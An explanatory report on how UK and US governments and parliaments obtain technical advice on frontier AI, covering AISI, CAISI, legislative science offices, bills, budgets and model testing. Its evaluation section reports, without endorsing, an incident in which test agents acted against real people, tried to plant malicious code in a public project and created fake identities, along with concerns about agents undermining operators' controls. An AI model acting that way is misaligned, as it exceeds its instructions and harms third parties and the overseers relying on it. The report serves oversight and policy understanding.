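# How governments and legislatures get technical advice on frontier AI: the UK and US AI institutes and parliamentary science offices

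## What science advice is, and why frontier AI makes it hard

Science advice is the supply of scientific and technical knowledge to people who make public decisions. Government scientists, parliamentary researchers, national academies and outside experts give it on subjects from vaccines to flood defences. In the past few years governments have also needed it on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write text and software, and increasingly work through long tasks on a computer without anyone directing the steps. A handful of companies build them. Very few ministers or legislators could examine a model themselves, but they have to decide whether and how to regulate those companies.

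### Advice to ministers and advice to legislators

Advisers to the executive (a president or ministers, with the departments and agencies under them) work inside a hierarchy. In the UK, several hundred thousand civil servants support roughly 120 ministers, who belong to one government and share a programme. An adviser to the executive usually knows which decision is coming, who will make it and which options that person would consider, so the adviser can recommend what to do.

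Legislators are a different audience. The UK Parliament has 650 MPs and several hundred peers, most of them from rival parties, who share a staff of only a few thousand. Much of their work is debating laws that ministers propose and questioning ministers about what they have done. Two members on opposite sides of a debate may well use the same briefing. Parliamentary researchers therefore set out the evidence so that either side can use it, and generally do not recommend what to do.

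Legislators also need advice in order to check the executive. Bennett (2026) writes in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* that one purpose of parliamentary research is to counteract the imbalance of information between parliament and government. Bennett heads that office, known as POST, which serves both Houses of the UK Parliament. During the Covid-19 pandemic, UK ministers said repeatedly that they relied on "the science". Tyler argued in *Scrutiny of government has been weak, but researchers can help it improve* that Parliament's own science advisers could have told MPs that this claim made no sense and given them an independent assessment of the latest research. Tyler is a former head of POST and was describing what advisers might have done, so this is a case for having them more than evidence that they work.

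### Two information gaps

Developers know more about their models than governments do, because they have the models themselves, the training records, their own test results and logs of customer use. Governments rely on what developers choose to show them and what government testers can find out.

In the UK those testers work at the AI Security Institute (AISI). In September 2026 AISI published a letter about Anthropic, a leading US developer, which by its own account was not letting any foreign organisation use its Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also mentions reports from that month that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review. In October Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said that AISI was now evaluating the latest generation, including Google's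 Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not name every model. AISI gets access before release under voluntary agreements, and Narayan conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A month later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party select committee that questions the government, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in UK safeguards.

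Governments, in turn, know more than legislators. On 29 November 2026 AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the pace of AI development. The next day Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs, and read out a series of key passages from the letter, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. In the last passage, AISI said it was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

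The gap was small in this case, because Prime Minister Burnham left the institute's hedge in and his office published the letter on the day of the hearing, according to the government's page for the letter (AI Security Institute, 2026). But he had the letter before MPs did and chose which passages to read out. He also read out only a conclusion, and an MP who doubted it would have needed the underlying test results. The gap between developers and the institute makes this one worse, because a minister cannot pass on to Parliament what a developer never showed the institute.

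### Four kinds of body

A testing institute, such as AISI, is a government body that examines AI models itself. AISI's US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Both institutes belong to the executive, so legislators learn about their work from ministers, officials, or the institutes' own publications.

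A legislative science office belongs to a legislature and answers to its members. The UK Parliament has POST. The US Congress once had the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and now has a science and technology team, STAA, inside its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). These offices mostly collect and explain other people's findings.

Plenty of parliaments manage without one. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a running survey by the world association of national parliaments, covered parliamentary action on AI in 68 countries by May 2026. Austria's parliament, for instance, commissioned a monitoring report on AI from an institute of the Austrian Academy of Sciences. Australia's relies on the executive and on civil society, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *How should the Australian Parliament get its science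 advice?*, which points to a weakness in that arrangement: committees can hear flatly contradictory testimony, and members without expertise struggle to tell which of it is sound. (The academy has an interest here, since outsourcing advice to a learned academy is one of the alternatives it describes.)

A regulator with in-house experts can do more than advise, because it has legal powers over companies. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The UK has no such regulator for frontier AI.

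An expert panel brings together scientists from outside government to assess the state of knowledge, often for many countries. The best-known panel on frontier AI writes the International AI Safety Report. A panel can draw on a wide range of expertise, but it reports at intervals and relies largely on evidence that others have made public.

### What legislators do with evidence

*Use of research evidence in legislatures* (Ouimet, Beaumier and colleagues, 2023) reviews 21 empirical studies of how lawmakers use research, most of them from the United States, and sorts the uses into three main types. In instrumental use, evidence helps to settle a particular decision. In conceptual use, it changes how a legislator thinks about a problem, whether or not a decision follows. In symbolic use, also called tactical use, a legislator uses evidence for a strategic or political purpose, often to support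 a position already taken.

*Guardrails for growth* comes close to instrumental use. The committee heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary of the evidence in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. In response, it recommended a bill under which a new regulator could require independent verification of safety claims. But the committee had opened its inquiry only on 13 October, and a day later its chair, Liam Byrne, declared that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control" (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Members agreed the report within four weeks. Some of the evidence probably confirmed what they already thought.

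Narayan's written statement to the House of Commons on 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), is an example of evidence that MPs could use conceptually. He described how AI agents (models that act through software tools) had taken consequential actions over the summer that their operators never intended. In each case, people gave the agent a task and left it alone for hours or days, and the agent worked out its own method. An MP who had thought of AI risk as bad people misusing a tool would have made conceptual use of this evidence if it led them to worry about tools exceeding their instructions as well. Others might not have noticed the change, because a written statement doesn't require a vote.

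Burnham's reading from the AISI letter looks more like symbolic use, because he was arguing for an international agreement on AI safety and used the passages to support his case. The label does not imply that he misused them. An opponent of new rules could do much the same with the select committee's own calculation that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

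It is less clear how common each type is. Ouimet and colleagues found that studies had most often observed symbolic or tactical use. *For what purposes is research evidence used in legislatures?* (Ouimet, 2023) connects this with the adversarial character of legislative debate. By contrast, researchers writing for the William T. Grant Foundation, a US research funder, found mostly conceptual use in 786 congressional documents on childhood obesity, which included bills, hearings and floor debates from 2000 to 2014. They classed 68% of 6,684 instances of research use as conceptual, 13% as instrumental and 12% as tactical.

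Much of this disagreement may be about definitions. The obesity researchers inferred conceptual use when a speaker gave the evidence before the conclusion, and suspected tactical use when the conclusion came first. They also counted attempts to change other people's understanding as conceptual. Attempts to persuade other policymakers made up 73% of their conceptual cases, or about half of everything they coded, and a stricter coder could have called many of these tactical. Instrumental use is not the most common by either count, so an adviser who looks only for changed votes will miss most uses of evidence in a legislature.

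### What is different about frontier AI

An adviser on climate or vaccines can start from a large published literature. Almost none exists for a new frontier model on the day of release, so anyone who wants to know what the model can do has to run it. The basic method is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Evaluations require access to the model, computing power, and staff whom the developers are also trying to hire. They also carry some risk. Narayan named AISI, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, among the organisations that had reported incidents over the summer.

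Private companies own the evidence in other fields too. Drug companies, for example, hold most of the early evidence on a new medicine, but the law makes them submit trial data to a regulator before they can sell it. UK law puts no comparable duty on developers of frontier models. The lack of mandatory safety assessments before deployment is another of the select committee's ten gaps.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single capability index. In July 2026 it published how long each model had ranked first. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models took first place between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead was about seven weeks. This somewhat overstates how often the lead changed, because Epoch counts any rise in the estimated score,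 even one smaller than the margin of error. Several leads would be longer if it counted only statistically significant rises. Even so, a POST briefing typically takes three to six months to produce, and with a new leader every seven weeks, the top model would change two to four times in that period.

AISI's own findings have dated just as fast. It measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete on their own, and it first estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate had fallen to under five months, as ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* recounts, and in September Narayan told the House that the most recent models were substantially exceeding even that trend. This matters for anyone planning legislation. Doubling every eight months multiplies task length by a little under three in a year, while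 doubling every five months multiplies it by more than five. An MP working from last year's briefing would be badly wrong about next year. (Some advice keeps much better. Whether a government has the legal right to test a model does not depend on which model is in front.)

Frontier AI combines several of the obstacles that Ouimet lists in his summary of the review. Legislators use research less when it arrives late or out of date, when findings conflict, when the uncertainty seems too great, and when the issue is prominent and polarising. Interest groups that can answer a legislator's question quickly have an advantage over slower researchers. The frontier AI companies with the most to gain or lose from a law also know the most about its subject, and they can reply the same day.

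The main bodies in the UK and the US date from two periods. The legislative offices came first, and the testing institutes followed only in 2023:

- **1972:** The US Congress creates OTA.
- **1989:** A group of UK parliamentarians founds POST.
- **1995:** OTA closes after Congress withdraws its funding.
- **2019:** GAO sets up STAA.
- **2023:** The UK and US governments each announce an AI Safety Institute.
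- **2025:** The UK renames its institute the AI Security Institute in February, and the US renames its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

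## How the UK and US institutes were set up, funded and staffed

The UK and US governments both announced their testing institutes in November 2023, without waiting for legislation. In the UK, the idea grew out of a meeting at 10 Downing Street earlier that year between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis). In a New York Times article that The Indian Express carried in May 2026, Sunak recalled them telling him that AI was improving faster and faster, and that this would affect employment, national security and government. He said the speed had surprised even them.

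Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was learning about AI from the people who sold it, and few civil servants could have checked what they told him. In 2023 his government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce to hire people who could check such claims, and the technology investor Ian Hogarth chaired it. That November, Sunak hosted a summit of world leaders on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where he announced a UK AI Safety Institute. The taskforce became that institute, and Hogarth now chairs it.

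The US institute began with President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. The Commerce Department put it inside NIST, and its early tasks were to assess risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring outside organisations together in a consortium, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. NIST had staff who knew how to measure things and write standards. But it is not a regulator, and companies can generally ignore its AI guidance, so the new institute had the same limits from the start.

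Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, in his first week back in office. The new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the US institute but gave it a different job.

### What changed with the names

Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced the UK's change first, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that the institute's staff were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. "They are not politicians – nor should they be," he said. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, saying that other programmes in his department would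 deal with bias and discrimination.

The institute's remit still extended beyond the misuse of AI, although the word "Security" in its new name suggests otherwise. Kyle put misuse first, by people such as hackers, fraudsters and would-be makers of biological weapons. But he also told the conference that the institute wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and his letter repeated a warning from the International AI Safety Report that risks might come from the models themselves. AISI's letter to the Prime Minister in November 2026, which included a passage about losing control of AI, was therefore well within the remit that Kyle had set.

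Kyle also created a criminal misuse team to research crime with the Home Office, and told the institute to test models from any country, whether open (free to download) or closed. He reassured developers that the testing was not a barrier to market access.

In his announcement on 3 June 2025, Lutnick was much more critical of the institute's past. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, although the standards had always been voluntary. CAISI was now meant to help American companies compete, examine foreign AI, including for hidden backdoors, and guard against what the administration regarded as overregulation by foreign governments. It would still evaluate capabilities that could threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

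In March 2026 NIST briefed its outside advisers on CAISI's five focus areas (NIST, 2026). Two were about spreading American AI, at home and abroad, and one was about tracking competition with China. The other two were about deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries, and none of the five was about loss of control.

CAISI's work seems to have changed less than the description of it. Two people familiar with CAISI said that it was still testing frontier models much as it had under Biden, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026. In the autumn of 2026, CAISI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. These practices address loss of control, since they are meant for cases where AI agents act without instruction and undermine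 their operators' controls, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

The US institute changed its name again after Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order applies to non-statutory documents and makes an exception where the law provides otherwise, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. Trump could not have changed the name so easily if Congress had written it into law.

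### Money and staff

The two institutes have similar jobs and similarly weak powers. They differ most in size.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Commerce Department, through NIST |
| Legal basis | Ministers' decision; no statute | Executive decision; no statute of its own |
| Money per year | Roughly $80 million to $90 million (£60 million to £67 million), estimated from press comparisons | $10 million appropriated for fiscal 2026; about $15 million available with a loan |
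| Staff | Roughly 100 (May 2026) | Perhaps 30 (July 2026), estimated from a press comparison |
| Powers over developers | None | None |
| Stated purpose | Research on the most serious AI risks, as evidence for policymakers | Evaluate and promote American AI while keeping it secure; develop voluntary standards |

The most quoted figure for AISI's funding, £360 million (about $480 million), is a total. It is 48 times CAISI's $10 million for a single year, a ratio that greatly overstates the gap in annual funding. The Associated Press put CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so AISI would get around $80 million a year. Transformer estimates that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. The two estimates roughly agree if that multiple starts from the $15 million that Transformer gives for CAISI. If it starts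 from $10 million, AISI gets less than $60 million. At the £60 million to £67 million a year implied by the two estimates when they agree, £360 million would last more than five years. AISI was only two and a half years old when the New York Times used the figure, so the total probably includes funding for future years.

Reported figures for CAISI's own budget also differ. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as CAISI received in each of the two previous years. Transformer's figure of $15 million includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology. CAISI is spreading the loan over two years, so it raises the budget only temporarily.

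Staff numbers are less certain. The New York Times counted roughly 100 people at AISI in May 2026. Transformer wrote in July that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which would leave CAISI with about 30. This estimate assumes that both publications counted the same thing, and a count of researchers could easily be much smaller than a count of all staff.

Some evidence suggests that an institute's size affects what it finds. Transformer looked at the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models. Both companies' documents listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. I would not read too much into this, since developers choose whom to credit and CAISI does some classified work, but I would expect this result if CAISI has a third as many staff as AISI.

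### Hiring people whom laboratories pay far more

AISI pays staff outside its senior leadership up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. That is high for a British civil servant, but many staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Hogarth, an early backer of Anthropic, gave up any later gains when he sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 its value was approaching $900 billion.

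Neither government can match that pay, so both recruit people who will accept less for a while. Some AISI staff call their time there a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American computer scientist, joined AISI after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. He now leads the team that tries to break through models' safeguards, and he can see companies fix the weaknesses it finds. AISI also recruits from the intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May 2026, had been a top AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's communications intelligence agency.

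In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science and technology official, told the House Science Committee that government finds it hard to recruit in general, and even harder to recruit testing experts who could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to bring in talented people for tours of duty, which he said "does require resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In March, NIST had asked its advisers how to recruit AI researchers faster.

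US law lets NIST appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal pay rules. The bills now before Congress would cap such experts' pay at the Vice President's salary, which is a small fraction of what the best-paid researchers earn at AI laboratories. More money would therefore help CAISI mainly by paying for more posts and computing power, and recruits would still need a reason other than pay to join.

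CAISI also chairs a taskforce that brings in specialists from the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and other parts of the government. Outside organisations also help. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI and released in October 2026. The questions concern chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses, and the test measures how much a model helps with them.

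Because tours of duty are temporary, an institute that depends on them has to keep replacing people who know how its tests work, and the obvious next employer for many of them is an AI developer. CAISI has also lost directors. The administration removed one within days of his hiring in April 2026, and his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

### What it means to have no statute

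AISI and CAISI have no legal guarantee of existence, so the executive can reshape or close them at will, and they have no legal powers over companies.

CAISI has no guaranteed existence. Since June 2025 the administration has renamed it twice and rewritten its purpose, and in June 2026 it stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, all without needing a vote in Congress. In the UK, Kyle could also change AISI's remit without a vote in Parliament. He promised to keep both Houses informed about the institute's work, but another minister could stop doing so.

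Because AISI has no statutory powers, a developer can refuse to cooperate with it. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give it such powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, but did not mention the institute.

Officials can also ignore an institute. Nobody had a legal duty to listen to CAISI when the US administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do, and CAISI seems to have tested it days before it went offline. But Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders.

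AISI also has no statutory basis, but it appears to have more influence. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. Technical advisers can therefore be heard without a statute, but personal access is easier to lose than a statutory role, for example when a prime minister leaves.

An institute outside statute is easier to set up and change. Sunak could create AISI quickly, and Kyle could redirect it within a day. A law that defined frontier AI in detail might also soon be out of date. That argument is weaker against a law that fixes only an institute's existence and broad duties and leaves the technical definitions to officials, roughly as the main US bill would.

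### Three bills in Congress

When Congress *authorizes* money, it sets out what an agency may receive for a purpose, but the agency gets the funds only when Congress *appropriates* them, usually for one year. CAISI already receives appropriations without a statute of its own. Congress could also authorize $100 million for it and then appropriate only $10 million.

The earliest of the three is the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952). Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced it on 26 February, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It would require NIST to set up the centre within 90 days. The centre would help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI, but its director would gain no new enforcement authority. Only the centre and the company could see confidential material the company volunteered, so legislators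 would have to rely on aggregated information.

The U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is much more ambitious. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June. It would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029 and remove the limit of 15 on specially paid experts. It would list 27 duties for CAISI, including licensing the private organisations that audit frontier developers and referring possible violations to the Attorney General. CAISI could also charge fees to auditors and large developers, and spend them without waiting for an appropriation. That would protect part of its budget from Congress's yearly decisions, but make it partly dependent on money from the companies it examines.

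The draft also contained a provision to override state AI laws, which most Democrats thought too broad. Transformer judged in July that this had left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Obernolte and Trahan have tried to pass parts of it separately.

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, is Obernolte's narrower bill and has made the most progress. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. The centre would evaluate American and foreign AI systems and report to Congress every year. Officials would have 180 days to define which systems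 it covers, and could revise the definition later.

The bill would address the Mythos problem by requiring the White House to include CAISI's director in any interagency process on AI policy, and by allowing the director to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The president's advisers could still disregard what CAISI told them.

In other respects the bill would protect CAISI less than the word "codify" suggests. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, with no fixed term and no restriction on dismissal. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to. CAISI would have no regulatory or enforcement authority, and developers would still take part voluntarily. The section would expire five years after enactment. Until then, an administration could not lawfully abolish CAISI, which might reassure people considering working there.

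Accounts differ about an attempt to increase the $20 million. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the discussions, wrote that a procedural rule had stopped funding amendments before anyone formally introduced them. The rule barred an introduced bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was then $20 million. Roll Call and FedScoop report that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million at the committee's meeting and then withdrew it. Roll Call quotes him explaining that it was not yet possible to know exactly how much CAISI needed.

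Roll Call's and FedScoop's accounts of the meeting are more likely to be right, though the ceiling may still explain why Obernolte withdrew the amendment. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chair, supported a higher figure but warned against authorizing CAISI in a way that would "undermine future progress on the bill". Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. The disagreement seems to have been about timing and procedure, since leading members of both parties wanted more funding for CAISI.

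At the July hearing, Obernolte was still arguing for about $100 million a year, and the full House had not yet voted on the bill. In November, the Associated Press still reported CAISI's allocation as $10 million. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses.

### The institutes since the summer of 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister between May and September 2026. The AI Security Institute appears to have stayed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The web page with the institute's November letter to Burnham still lists it there, although that line is part of a standard footer and could be out of date if the institute has moved. The letter came from two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

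Leung kept her access to the centre of government. In September the Cabinet Office announced that she would also be Security Advisor to the AI Taskforce, which is newer than the taskforce Hogarth chaired in 2023 (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). AISI now faces growing demands for regulation, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path.

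CAISI's position is less settled. On 29 September Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports that companies promised to monitor their own models, commission independent assessments and set up board committees to receive the audit reports. These terms give CAISI no obvious role, since the companies would hire the assessors and their own boards would receive the reports. By early November the administration had not said how it would check companies' compliance. CAISI could do this, but it would be difficult on $10 million a year.

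In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its remit covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how AI companies report breaches. CAISI already works on most of these subjects but lacks Clayton's direct access to the president.

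On 12 October Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November two former officials gave the Associated Press a slightly different account, saying CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think the arrangement could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics fear political interference with its findings.

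CAISI still has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release. In November it had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. The Force's 120 days end in early 2027, when the administration can extend the Force's work or transfer it to another body.

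## How the institutes obtain and test models

The institutes have no powers over developers, so tests of unreleased models begin with a voluntary agreement. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding in which they agreed to give the US institute access to their models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. The UK institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that year, and it now also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

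Such an agreement gives an institute no remedy if a developer submits a model late, submits some models and not others, or stops because its own government objects. (The EU AI Office, by contrast, has a legal power to demand access.)

### What the developer hands over

The institutes can most easily test a released product, which anyone can buy, but the findings then come too late to influence the release. For a test before release, the developer supplies a checkpoint, a saved version of a model that may still be in training. The developer can keep improving the model afterwards, so customers may get a more capable version than the one the institute tested.

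Institutes may also ask for a version of a model without its safeguards. Developers usually run their models behind classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. AISI has some of these switched off for its cybersecurity tests because it wants to measure the most that a model can do. With the filters on, a low score could mean either that the model is weak or that the filters work. Results from these tests apply to the underlying model rather than the product on sale, so a minister who hears that a model can break into a company's network should ask which one AISI tested.

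Some developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. An institute can download these without asking the developer, so CAISI can test a leading Chinese model more easily than an unreleased American one.

### Choosing the tests

AISI has published more about its cybersecurity tests than about most of its other work. The smaller tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden data. The larger ones are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to link many steps into a complete attack.

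How a model compares with others can depend on which tests are used. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 rated the model roughly level with the leading American models. CAISI ran other tests, including a private software engineering test, and V4 fell behind on several of them. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not have picked tests because V4 did badly on them.

Models can learn the answers to widely distributed tests during training. Scale AI and CAISI kept the data for their chemistry test private for this reason, Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop. But keeping the data private also prevents outsiders from checking the test.

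Good tests also become obsolete quickly. AISI spent five months building a cyber range called Zero Energy, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results for the first models tested on the range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. Henry de Zoete, who leads AISI, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

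### Running them

A model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers run each task several times. They also limit how long the model may work, measured in tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for each of the smaller challenges it uses to track progress over time, and up to 100 million for an attempt on a range. Performance was still improving at 100 million, so a low limit understates what a model can do, but it keeps results comparable from year to year.

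Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error in Zero Energy gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models still had no login details, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, so the error alone does not explain the result. But AISI does not yet know whether the newer models would have got in from outside.

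A much more serious failure occurred in July 2026, when AISI was comparing an old range with a new one, using seven models over 122 runs. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took action against real people and organisations without being told to. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to vouch for it. The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

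AISI points out that the overwhelming majority of the 122 runs across the seven models went as intended, but nine of the 43 runs by Anthropic's Mythos 5, or about one in five, went wrong. That rate is only a rough guide, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no solution within the rules, but agents also broke the rules when their instructions were correct.

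AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its testing around 1 October: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

### Scoring, feedback and publication

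Whether a model completed an attack is fairly easy to score, but the attack's difficulty is harder to measure. AISI measures it by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, given 2.5 million tokens per task and tasks similar to AISI's own. A briefing that mentioned only "16-minute tasks" would omit the success rate, the token limit and the kind of task.

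The human times are uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, and only six tasks were eight hours or longer. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could not tell how much longer a task would have to be before the model started to fail. The trend is more certain. In February, AISI estimated that task length was doubling every 4.7 months, and this figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model AISI leaves out. Results from METR, a research non-profit that runs a similar measurement on software tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

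The institute also tells the developer privately what it found, ideally early enough to fix problems before release. The developer then decides what to change. Legislators can see very little of this, and an MP will usually learn whether the developer fixed a weakness only if the developer or the institute chooses to disclose it.

News coverage can further change the impression that the institute's published results give. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that its median run took 15.4 hours. Engadget put the five-hour figure in its headline and gave the median in the article. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gave only the fastest time, which a reader would assume was typical.

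CAISI's findings face an earlier obstacle, because the administration stopped it from publishing model assessments in June 2026.

### A worked case: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its findings six days later. AISI had tested the model before deployment, explicitly instructing it to attack target networks and giving it access to them.

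On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The result that attracted most attention came from a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

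Mythos Preview made ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. It completed all 32 steps in three of them, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps across the ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office network that comes first, so the result is little evidence either way about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

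AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concludes that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. The test range had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

In May AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Ten attempts at each are too few to establish that the model's underlying success rate is twice as high on The Last Ones. A 95% exact binomial interval gives the range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with a result. For three successes in ten, it runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were below 7%, three or more successes would occur less than 2.5% of the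 time, and if it were above 65%, three or fewer would be just as rare.

| Model | Range | Completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
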